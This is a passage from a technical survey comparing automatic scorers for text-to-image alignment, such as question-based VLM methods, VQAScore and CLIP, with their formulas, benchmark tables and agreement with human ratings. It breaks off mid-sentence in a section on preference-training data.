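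A VLM may also contradict itself, answering that an image has no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by recording which questions depend on which. For a prompt about two green dogs on a table, a language model lists single facts: there are dogs, there is a table, the dogs are green, there are two of them, and they are on the table. Each fact becomes a yes-or-no question. The questions about colour and number depend on there being dogs, and the one about position depends on both the dogs and the table. If the VLM answers "no" to a question, the method skips every question that depends on it.

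Let $a_i$ be 1 if the VLM answers "yes" to question $i$ and 0 if it answers "no", and let $A(i)$ be the set of questions that $i$ depends on. If a skipped question counts as a failure, the score is

$$\text{DSG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \prod_{j \in A(i)} a_j$$

The three green dogs again score 0.8, because only the question about number fails. The ordering matters for an image like an empty green table. Suppose the VLM correctly finds a table and no dogs, but wrongly answers that the dogs are green and on the table. The image then scores 3 out of 5 without the ordering and 1 out of 5 with it.

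Cho and colleagues also wanted each question to cover only one fact, since a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean either that there is no motorcycle or that it isn't blue. Experts who read the questions for 30 prompts judged that 96.5% of Cho and colleagues' questions covered only one fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

### Asking a single question

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't establish which person is angry. On Winoground, the benchmark of reordered captions, TIFA and the Davidsonian method both did no better than chance, even with the same VLM that Lin and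 colleagues used successfully in their own method.

Their method, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question and reads off the probability that the VLM's answer is "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image},\ \text{"Does this figure show 'two green dogs on a table'?"})$$

The question ends with a request to answer yes or no. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score $\ell_w$, and turns these into probabilities, so

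$$P(\text{"Yes"}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$$

This score should be low for the three green dogs, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the count, the colour or the table.

The probability can still rank two images when the VLM would answer "Yes" to both, so a picker rarely faces a tie.

CLIP-FlanT5, a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained for this purpose, also uses CLIP's image encoder, but it works from a series of CLIP vectors instead of the single summary vector.

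### Combining the probabilities

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combined TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Their method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question for each element, such as "How many dogs are in the image?", and takes the probability $p_i$ that the VLM gives to the right answer. It then averages these in one of two ways:

$$\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

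The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates what share of the elements are right. The geometric mean (GM) drops sharply if one element is wrong, so it is better for deciding whether the whole image is correct. For the three green dogs, suppose the VLM gives "two" a probability of 0.001 and every other right answer 0.99. The AM is then 0.79 and the GM is 0.25.

The geometric mean is still not the probability that everything is right. A wrong element also lowers it less when the prompt is long. If one element has a probability of 0.01 and the rest are certain, the score is 0.22 for a prompt with three elements and 0.63 for one with ten. This may partly explain why its averages are too high. People judged 31.0% of the images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully correct, while the geometric mean gave them an average score of 44.6%.

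Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA on 800 prompts written from templates, with 100 prompts for each length from three to ten elements. The prompts combine 40 objects, 18 colours, materials and patterns, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. Eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, made images for them. For half of the benchmark, an annotator marked each element that appeared correctly in the image, and an image counted as correct only if every element did. Each image had one annotator because all three annotators in a pilot had agreed on 91% of cases.

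The table gives each method's AUROC in percent. The methods in the first three columns use the same open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. "Rewritten" means the generator received a longer version of the prompt, but the scorers always used the original.

| Method | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Both | Both, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 86.6 |
| VQAScore | 93.5 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
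| Soft-TIFA (AM) | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Soft-TIFA (GM) | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 90.6 |

With Qwen3-VL as the VLM, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean does best, but its lead over VQAScore comes mostly from the rewritten prompts. On the original prompts the lead is only 0.7 points, and with GPT-4o as the VLM, VQAScore does slightly better. But Soft-TIFA led by five or six points with two older versions of Qwen, so its advantage with Qwen models is probably real.

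The test also suits Soft-TIFA well. Its prompts are built from templates, so matching templates can produce questions that cover every element. An ordinary user's prompt would need a language model to split it into elements. The AUROC also seems to pool images from different prompts. Gemini got 58% of the three-element prompts right but only 4% of the ten-element ones, so a scorer could do fairly well just by giving low scores to images from long prompts. Its accuracy at picking the best of several images for one prompt could be quite different.

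### Rules learned from preferences

AutoRubric-T2I, published by Kao and colleagues in May 2026, learns written rules from preferences. It applies the same list of about 20 rules to every image instead of taking its questions from the prompt. The VLM receives the prompt with each rule, along with an instruction to answer "yes" if the rule concerns something the prompt doesn't mention.

The 256 preference pairs that it learns from are not a random sample. Kao and colleagues chose pairs with varied prompts and a clear difference between the images, as estimated by an existing reward model. Gemini 3 Flash writes the candidate rules, and a smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores both images of every pair on each of them. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the first image's score minus the second's on rule $j$ for pair $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second.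 The weights $w_j$ minimise

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(y_i \sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the penalty that removes redundant rules. The method also drops rules with negative weights, since following such a rule would lower an image's score. It runs for ten rounds, using 16 misranked pairs at a time to propose new rules. It drops a pair after selecting it four times, since the pair's label may be wrong.

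The rules beat trained reward models on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but the trained models are clearly more accurate on their own test sets. On HPSv3's test set, rules learned from HPSv3's data were right 63.9% of the time and HPSv3 itself 74.0%. The rules' accuracy also depends heavily on the VLM that applies them. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose to 71.4%, barely above the 70.8% that Gemini reached by comparing the two images directly. So for a strong VLM, the main benefit of the rules is that they provide a usable score for a single image.

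In the list of rules learned from HPSv3's data, the one with the largest weight (1.52) rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth" over literal accuracy, including object counts, when the image looks much better. The rule that an image must include all the main subjects has a weight of only 0.10. Under this list, an image of three beautifully lit green dogs could easily outscore an image of two plain ones, even if the prompt asked for two.

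### Typical errors

Counting is difficult for both detectors and VLMs. A detector can put overlapping dogs in a single box, and GenEval only tests counts up to four. In 2023, Cho and colleagues found that even the latest VLMs could not reliably count to five, and that the best one they tested, Google's PaLI, got about 40% of counting questions wrong. VLMs have improved a lot since then. In Kamath and colleagues' test, which includes counts up to seven, Soft-TIFA's average counting scores roughly matched human scores, though averages can hide errors on individual images.

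The VLMs of that period also answered "yes" too often. PaLI's answers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average of 80.5%, while people's answers to the same questions gave it 59.1%. When asked whether a sign contained particular words, PaLI nearly always answered "yes" if there was any text. Lin and colleagues report that another VLM, LLaVA-1.5, answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions on Winoground whose right answer was "no". Newer VLMs can err in the other direction. For relations such as "chasing" and "jumping over", Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL gave recent generators an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%.

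A detector can only find the kinds of object it has learned. COCO includes dogs but not rabbits, so GenEval couldn't check the green rabbit that Fan and colleagues used in training. It can count people but not their fingers. The detector may also fail to recognise a familiar object in an unusual setting. Kamath and colleagues show a correct picture of a dining table that the detector labelled a bench, perhaps because tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them. In another of their examples, it labelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird. Drawings and clip art cause similar errors. These failures help explain why GenEval's scores match human judgments less well on newer generators' images than they did on older ones.

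The position rule fails for unusual viewpoints. In an image seen from directly overhead, the centre of a dog standing in the middle of a table is at the same height in the picture as the table's centre, so the rule does not count the dog as "above" the table. The rule can also reject a suitcase that is under a table because their bounding boxes overlap too much. A VLM does not use this rule, but it still has to interpret the scene correctly.

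*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju et al., 2026) adds that question-based scorers mostly ignore distortions. If the prompt asks for a green dog, an image of a green dog with a melted leg passes every question. This is arguably correct if the score is meant to measure only prompt fidelity, but training a generator on it would do little to prevent such distortions.

### Cost and gradients

All of these VLM-based scores need far more computation than a cosine similarity. In 2023, TIFA took about 1.6 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, or fewer than 40 images a minute, plus one language model call for each new prompt. Hessel and colleagues had scored about 4,000 pairs a minute with CLIP on a consumer card. At TIFA's speed, one card would have taken about 2,500 years to filter the 50 billion pairs behind LAION-5B. But scoring 16 candidates for a single prompt takes under half a minute, which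 is often acceptable, since Hu and colleagues note that generating the images took longer than scoring them.

Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring an image takes about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ arithmetic operations with a reward model built on CLIP, $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ with one built on a VLM, and $5.1 \times 10^{14}$ with their method, AutoRubric-T2I, which runs the VLM 20 times. AutoRubric-T2I therefore uses about 3,400 times as much computation as a CLIP-based model, but it needs hardly any human labels. Marjit and colleagues reduce computation by training VLMs with two and four billion parameters to write the questions as well as answer them, using training examples from a VLM with 235 billion parameters.

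The methods also differ in whether training can follow their gradients back to the pixels, as it can with CLIP's cosine. GenEval counts boxes and applies thresholds, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves its score exactly the same and gives no hint of how to improve it. TIFA and the Davidsonian method have the same problem, because they only register whether an answer is right. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA are smooth functions of the VLM's raw scores, so with an open VLM they should be differentiable in principle, although computing the gradient through billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. The geometric mean has a useful property here. Its slope with respect to each probability is

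$$\frac{\partial\, \text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{\text{Soft-TIFA}_{\text{GM}}}{N\, p_i}$$

which is largest for the element with the lowest probability. For the three green dogs, a small gain in the probability of "two" would raise the score far more than an equal gain for "green".

Best-of-n and the kind of reinforcement learning Fan and colleagues used need only a score for each finished image, not a gradient from the scorer. Any of these scores can therefore serve as a training target, even GenEval's zeros and ones, as long as the generator sometimes gets an image right.

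## How well the scores agree with human ratings across kinds of prompt

It makes sense to check how well a scorer agrees with people before using it to pick images or train a generator. The usual test is to generate images for a set of prompts, have people rate how well each image matches its prompt, and calculate how closely the scores follow the ratings. Doing this separately for colour, counting and other kinds of prompt shows where a scorer is weak. Published results can look contradictory, partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways. For example, CLIP is near the bottom in one study and competitive in another.

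### How the measure changes the ranking

Per-prompt AUROC and accuracy on side-by-side choices compare images for the same prompt, whereas correlation usually pools images from many prompts. Spearman's correlation, the most common kind here, compares the order of the scores with the order of the ratings. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. To do well on pooled images, a scorer must give comparable scores to a good image of two dogs and a good image of a red vase.

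*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of the difference. Generator A is far better than B on one prompt and very slightly worse on two others, so A is better overall. A scorer gives A's three images 0.1 each and B's images 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It scores the better image higher on every prompt, but B's average score is far higher than A's.

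Something similar happened with real ratings. Wiles and colleagues had people rate single images from 1 to 5 and choose between two images for the same prompt. The table shows the results for prompts written to test particular skills.

| Scorer | Spearman correlation with ratings | Accuracy on side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| Davidsonian method | 0.45 | 58.1% |
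| VQAScore | 0.57 | 76.5% |

CLIP has the lowest correlation with human ratings but beats TIFA and the Davidsonian method on side-by-side choices. Ties are probably part of the reason. For one prompt, the Davidsonian method scored all four generators' images 0.25, and a tie can't match a person's preference for one of them. VQAScore rarely produces ties and did best on both measures.

Human ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. On the prompts where raters agreed most, ratings of single images predicted people's side-by-side choices only about 70% of the time.

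Pooling images from different generators can also inflate a scorer's measured agreement with human ratings. Suppose half of the images come from a generator that is right 80% of the time and half from one that is right 20% of the time. A scorer that ignored the prompt and simply scored the better generator's images higher would get an AUROC of 0.80 on the pooled images, but it would be useless for choosing among one generator's images. Wiles and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the correlation for each generator separately and averaging the results.

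### TIA2: fifty images per prompt from one generator

Kim and colleagues avoid both kinds of pooling in their benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment). They used only Stable Diffusion v2.1 to generate 50 images for each of 550 prompts, 27,500 in total, and took the majority verdict of three people on each image.

The counting set has 150 prompts, which ask for each of 25 kinds of object in quantities from one to six. The composition set has 300 prompts, one for each pair of these kinds, such as "a cat and a dog". The comprehensive set has the other 100 prompts, which come from existing collections and include requests for styles, written text and spatial arrangements. Between 39% and 47% of the images in each set are good, so none of the sets is dominated by easy or impossible prompts. The table gives the average AUROC per prompt. BLIP-2 is a successor to BLIP, and TextNorm is Kim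 and colleagues' own method.

| Scorer | Counting | Composition | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.565 | 0.613 | 0.683 |
| ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.774 | 0.761 |
| PickScore | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.747 |
| TextNorm | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.788 |

CLIP is again worst at counting, where it does little better than guessing. Its result on composition is close to the 71% that Fan and colleagues found for similar prompts.

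Kim and colleagues also give the AUROC for each counting prompt. If we average these figures for each number used in the prompts, the preference reward models have a high AUROC only when the number is small.

| Number requested | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
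| Four | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Five | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Six | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

ImageReward is close to chance when the prompt asks for four or more objects, and PickScore is not much better at five and six. Perhaps people seldom ask for exactly six of something, so the preference data contains few examples. Results for individual prompts are noisy, especially when nearly all the images have the same label. For example, on the prompt for one automobile, CLIP's AUROC is 0 and PickScore's is 1.

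Different scorers can also make the same mistake, so agreement among them doesn't guarantee that they are right. CLIP (0.352 against 0.324), BLIP-2 (0.417 against 0.386), ImageReward (1.459 against 1.288) and PickScore (0.225 against 0.223) all score the wrong image of a book and a teddy bear higher than the right one.

TIA2 provides as little evidence on colour as on backgrounds. It has only ten colour prompts and reports no separate AUROC for them. People judged 91.2% of the images from these prompts good, which leaves only 44 bad images for testing a scorer.

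### TextNorm: comparing the prompt with altered prompts

TextNorm compares the image's score for the true prompt with its scores for altered prompts, using the softmax formula that Lee and colleagues had used in training. Write $r(x, z_0)$ for the score of image $x$ with the true prompt, and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for the altered prompts. The new score is

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x, z_0) = \frac{e^{r(x,z_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m} e^{r(x,z_j)/\tau}}$$

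Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "two dogs" and 0.29 for "three dogs", and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. The new score is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. A second altered prompt that also scored 0.29 would lower it to 0.58.

Suppose another image scores 0.33 for "two dogs" and 0.34 for "three dogs". For "two dogs", the original scorer ranks this image above the first, because 0.33 is more than 0.30. TextNorm gives it only 0.27 and ranks it below the first. More generally, TextNorm can remove a bias that depends only on the image, because adding the same amount to all of an image's scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out.

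Comparing an image's scores across altered prompts can't help if the scorer gives "two dogs" and "three dogs" the same score whatever the image shows. For counting, a simple rule can create the altered prompts by replacing the number. For more complicated prompts, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write alternatives, guided by examples of common generator errors. One such example, for "A blue bird and a brown bear", is "A blue bear and a brown bear, no bird in sight".

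The gain on counting, from PickScore's 0.731 to 0.807, is large but has more than one cause. The TextNorm results combine normalised scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For composition, Kim and colleagues average the two. For the other sets, they also subtract a penalty when the two disagree:

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the normalised score from scorer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over the $k$ scorers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Over the whole benchmark, normalising PickScore alone raised its AUROC by only 0.016, while adding ImageReward raised it by another 0.042, to 0.822. Kim and colleagues don't report the combination without normalisation, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from using two scorers. They also tuned the temperature and penalty lightly on this benchmark, which probably inflates the result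 a little.

The gains on counting are largest for four, five and six objects, where the original scorers do worst. For one object, however, TextNorm gets 0.72, while both scorers it combines get 0.81.

### Colour, count and relations

*T2I-CompBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested colour binding with prompts such as "a red book and a yellow vase". It used similar prompts for shape and texture, and others for spatial relations, interactions such as holding or wearing, and more complex scenes. Three online workers rated each image from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation between CLIP scores and these ratings was 0.28 for colour, 0.08 for shape, 0.40 for texture, 0.35 for spatial relations, 0.32 for interactions and 0.08 for complex scenes.

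Their own scorer for attributes runs BLIP on a separate question about each object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". It reached 0.80 for colour, 0.38 for shape and 0.70 for texture, compared with 0.62, 0.32 and 0.58 when BLIP was given the whole prompt as one question. Splitting probably helps most when the prompt divides neatly and the model is weak. Most of these prompts divide neatly into two phrases, and BLIP is much weaker than the VLMs used by Lin and colleagues, who argued that splitting a prompt can destroy its meaning.

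For interactions, CLIP had the highest correlation with human ratings of the scorers tested. The others either compared the prompt with a caption of the image or used MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, so they were fairly easy to outperform.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scorers to see whether any was best in every category. They used 2,400 images from a version of the same benchmark extended to include counting and three-dimensional arrangements. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. DA Score is based on questions about each object and its attributes.

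| Category | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | TIFA | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.580 | 0.684 | 0.678 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Count | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.473 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.405 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.734 | 0.423 | 0.701 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| 2D position | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.394 | 0.311 | 0.533 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
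| 3D position | 0.315 | 0.139 | 0.401 | 0.195 | 0.339 | Davidsonian, 0.427 |
| Interaction | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.512 | 0.351 | 0.495 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Complex | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.424 | 0.519 | 0.638 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

Six scorers each lead in at least one of the eight categories, but some of the leads are too small to mean much. The Davidsonian method leads on 3D position by only 0.011, while each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, given about 300 images per category. VQAScore leads in only two categories but has the highest average correlation over all eight, at 0.53, compared with 0.51 for ImageReward and 0.34 for CLIP. On this evidence, someone who needs one scorer for mixed prompts could reasonably choose VQAScore.

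PickScore's average correlation is only 0.30, lower than CLIP's, even though it easily beats CLIP on TIA2. This is probably because correlation within a category compares images from different prompts, and PickScore's training doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts, even though it can choose well between images for the same prompt.

CLIP's better result on texture than on colour is a little surprising, because both use prompts with two objects and two attributes. Perhaps some materials, such as leather or metal, suit only one of the objects, so generators seldom swap them and the errors they do make are ones CLIP can detect.

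The correlations vary between the two studies. On shape, CLIP's correlation with human ratings is 0.08 in Huang and colleagues' study and 0.29 in Kasaei and colleagues' study, although both used images from the same six generation methods. Small differences between scorers in either study are therefore weak evidence that one agrees with human ratings better than another.

*GenAI-Bench* includes prompts that test counting, comparison and negation, but doesn't report how well any scorer agrees with people on each type. Across all its image prompts, pairwise accuracy was 62.8% for VQAScore, 56.2% for PickScore and 50.3% for CLIPScore. The pairs include images for different prompts, and a scorer must also predict when people rated two images equally. VQAScore's developers built this benchmark, but the ranking at the top is the same as in Wiles and colleagues' side-by-side test.

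The benchmark does give average human ratings and average VQAScores for each skill, which allow a rough check.

| Generator | Count: people / VQAScore | Comparison: people / VQAScore | Negation: people / VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 2.8 / 0.66 | 2.6 / 0.61 | 2.9 / 0.50 |
| SD-XL | 3.2 / 0.71 | 2.9 / 0.64 | 2.9 / 0.49 |
| Midjourney v6 | 3.4 / 0.75 | 3.2 / 0.70 | 3.1 / 0.49 |
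| DALL-E 3 | 3.6 / 0.78 | 3.4 / 0.70 | 3.0 / 0.46 |

VQAScore ranks the four generators in the same order as people do on counting, and in nearly the same order on comparison. On negation, as in "a bookshelf with no books", it gives DALL-E 3 the lowest average, while people rate DALL-E 3 slightly above both versions of Stable Diffusion. VQAScore also seems to score negation prompts too low in general. It gives Stable Diffusion v2.1 a lower average on negation than on comparison, while people give it a higher one. These averages don't show how often VQAScore is wrong about individual images, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

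Wiles and colleagues calculated the correlation with human ratings for each skill. VQAScore did comparatively well on colour and shape, the Davidsonian method was better on prompts that combine several elements, and CLIP and TIFA were consistently poor. Every scorer did fairly badly on written text, artistic style and named people or places.

Better versions of CLIP still agree with human ratings less than the Davidsonian method does. On prompts from existing datasets, the correlation with 1-to-5 ratings was 0.16 for the small original CLIP and 0.22 for both a version of the same size trained on two billion image-text pairs and a much larger model trained on the same pairs. The Davidsonian method's correlation was 0.47.

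None of these studies measures agreement on backgrounds. T2I-CompBench has no background category, and neither do the skill-based prompts that Wiles and colleagues used. On *GenAI-Bench*'s "scene" prompts, VQAScore ranks the six image generators in the same order as people do, but this result doesn't show whether CLIP does. Fan and colleagues' 29 location prompts therefore remain the most direct evidence on CLIP and backgrounds.

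### The case for simple similarity scores

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about CLIP. They argue that a rating from 1 to 5 is subjective and may include the rater's taste, so they count errors instead. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, an image with a blue shirt has one error, and an image with a blue shirt and no fruit has two. A good scorer should give the second image a lower score. They don't compare an image that only has the wrong shirt colour with one that is only missing the fruit, since people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

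T2IScoreScore, the benchmark by Saxon and colleagues, has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images. The order score is the Spearman correlation between the scorer's ranking and the number of errors, and the separation score measures how much the scores differ between groups of images with different errors. The table gives both as percentages. "Natural errors" are mistakes that generators made on the original prompt. In much of the rest of the benchmark, Saxon and colleagues produced the errors deliberately by changing the prompt.

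| Scorer | Order, all | Order, natural errors | Separation, all | Separation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| Davidsonian with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |

The Davidsonian method orders images better than CLIP, by about eight points overall but by less than four on natural errors. CLIP has much higher separation scores and needs about a millionth of the computation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that similarity scores that need little computation are sufficient, or even preferable, for detecting errors in images for a fixed prompt.

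The separation score is weaker evidence than it looks. For two groups of images, it is

$$D = \max_s |F_1(s) - F_2(s)|$$

where $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of each group that score $s$ or less. Swapping the groups leaves $D$ unchanged, so a scorer that always preferred the worse images would do as well as one that always preferred the better ones. Small groups also favour scorers that rarely produce ties. Random scores without ties would give an average $D$ of 0.57 for two groups of three images, and exactly 1 for two groups of one. Saxon and colleagues' groups average only 3.4 images, so part of CLIP's advantage may come from chance differences between scores.

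The order score has the opposite bias. If two images have one error each, a scorer loses points for giving them 0.51 and 0.49 instead of exactly 0.5 each. Saxon and colleagues point out that this disadvantages CLIP, since its scores almost never tie. CLIP's order score is competitive despite this, so it is the stronger part of their case.

This result is compatible with CLIP's poor correlations elsewhere. Saxon and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, and CLIP also beats TIFA and the Davidsonian method in Wiles and colleagues' data when the prompt is fixed. Kasaei and colleagues compare images across prompts, where CLIP's scores are less meaningful. Many of the deliberate errors are also omissions, such as a missing teddy bear beside a Christmas tree, which even a bag-of-words scorer can detect. Saxon and colleagues' main results don't separate colour from count, so they don't contradict CLIP's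 0.595 on counting in TIA2.

How well CLIP does also depends on which scorers it is compared with. Saxon and colleagues tested TIFA, the Davidsonian method and two scorers that compare captions or give a rating, but not ImageReward, PickScore or VQAScore, each of which beats CLIP in at least one of the tests above that hold the prompt fixed. The findings support using CLIP over some of the early question-based scorers when choosing among images for one prompt, but not over the best scorers now available. CLIP is not the best scorer in any of Kasaei and colleagues' categories. They say that some "embedding-based" scorers outperform question-based ones, but they include ImageReward and HPS in that group.

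CLIP is less reliable for comparing generators. Wiles and colleagues found that, on the prompts where raters agreed most, CLIP reversed people's preference in two of the five comparisons where people clearly preferred one generator. It ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Google's Imagen and SDXL above Google's Muse. None of the other scorers tested reversed a clear preference. Both errors favoured a version of Stable Diffusion, as we would expect if CLIP favours generators built with CLIP, but two cases are too few to establish this.

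### Images chosen for their high scores

All of these tests use ordinary samples from a generator, or images that researchers chose for reasons other than a high score. Best-of-n picks the image with the highest score, so the scorer's rare large errors matter more. Suppose 1% of a generator's images for some prompt are wrong and have a flaw that makes the scorer rank them above all the others. If half of the images are wrong, these are 2% of the wrong ones, so they lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. A test with 50 images would often contain none of them, but best-of-16 would pick one 15% of the time, and best-of-256 would do so 92% of the time.

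Kim and colleagues report average precision for each scorer's five highest-ranked images out of 50, which is high when most of those five are good and the good ones come first. On counting prompts, it is 0.622 for CLIP, 0.711 for PickScore and 0.877 for TextNorm. Because this measure covers only the top of the ranking, it is closer to how a picker works, but five images out of 50 are little evidence about a flaw that occurs once in a thousand images.

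Training on a score is a harder test, because it changes which images the generator makes. A flaw that was too rare to appear among the original 27,500 images can become common if the scorer rewards it. Human labels on the original images can't show how well the scorer would rate the new ones, so Kim and colleagues also had people judge the output of generators fine-tuned on these scores.

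## Tests that hold the image or the prompt fixed

Two images generated from the same prompt usually differ in looks as well as content, so a reward model can pick the correct one just because it is prettier. To find out what a model responds to, researchers can keep the image and change the prompt, or keep the prompt and change the image.

Write the reward of image $x$ for prompt $z$ as

$$r(x,z) = g(x) + h(x,z)$$

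where $g(x)$ is the image's average reward over all prompts, and $h(x,z)$ is what this particular prompt adds or takes away. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs". A plain picture of two dogs might have $g = 0.2$ and $h = 1.0$, for a total of 1.2, while a beautiful picture of three dogs has $g = 1.5$ and $h = 0.1$, for a total of 1.6. The model then picks the wrong picture even though it can tell two dogs from three. Comparing the captions "two dogs" and "three dogs" for a single picture cancels $g$, so it would reveal this ability but not the bias towards beauty.

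### One image and two captions

In November 2026, Su and colleagues gave reward models an image with one true caption and one false caption, and checked which caption got the higher reward. They made these pairs from eight existing tests: Winoground, three parts of SugarCrepe, What'sUp, CountBench, and the relation and counting parts of CVBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. The first column instead shows how often each scorer matched people's choices between two images in ImageReward's test set.

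| Scorer | Human preferences | Winoground | What'sUp | CV-Count | CountBench | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 76.5 |
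| VQAScore | 56.8 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 79.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 89.4 |

CLIP and the three reward models from 2023 do little better than guessing on word order, position and CV-Count. ImageReward predicts preferences eight points better than CLIP, but their averages on the eight tests are almost the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM with no preference training, has by far the highest average but is among the worst at predicting preferences.

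Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model from which HPSv3 started, which would mean that preference training cut its Winoground accuracy from 83.4% to 66.9%. However, Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier version, so some of the drop may come from the difference between the two versions. Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence because they avoid this mismatch. When they trained a smaller VLM, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's data, its average on the eight tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The average for another VLM, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Preference training therefore seems to weaken visual skills, though perhaps by less than the HPSv3 comparison suggests.

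### Why the skills erode

The Bradley–Terry loss only requires the chosen image to score higher than the rejected one. If the chosen image usually looks better too, the network can reduce the loss by improving $g$, and keeping the features it once used for counting does little to reduce it further. Training changes the weights that produce those features, so the network can get worse at counting even though no label contradicts the correct count. More data of the same kind doesn't prevent this, since HPSv3 has the problem despite training on over a million pairs. Overfitting isn't the whole explanation, because early checkpoints did even worse on the visual tests.

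Su and colleagues tried three standard remedies on Qwen3-2B. Low-rank tuning (LoRA) restricts how far training can change each weight matrix. It preserved slightly more visual skill but made the model worse at predicting preferences, and tuning fewer layers did much the same. They also merged the original weights $\phi_0$ with the tuned weights $\phi_1$:

$$\phi = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_0 + \lambda\,\phi_1$$

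No mixture predicted preferences better than the tuned model alone, and the mixtures scored lower on the visual tests than linear interpolation between the two endpoints' scores would predict. The third remedy, training the VLM's probability of answering "Yes", preserved the visual skills best but somewhat reduced preference accuracy.

### CrossPairs

Their own remedy changes the data. For an ordinary preference pair, with chosen image $x_w$ and rejected image $x_l$, the loss depends on

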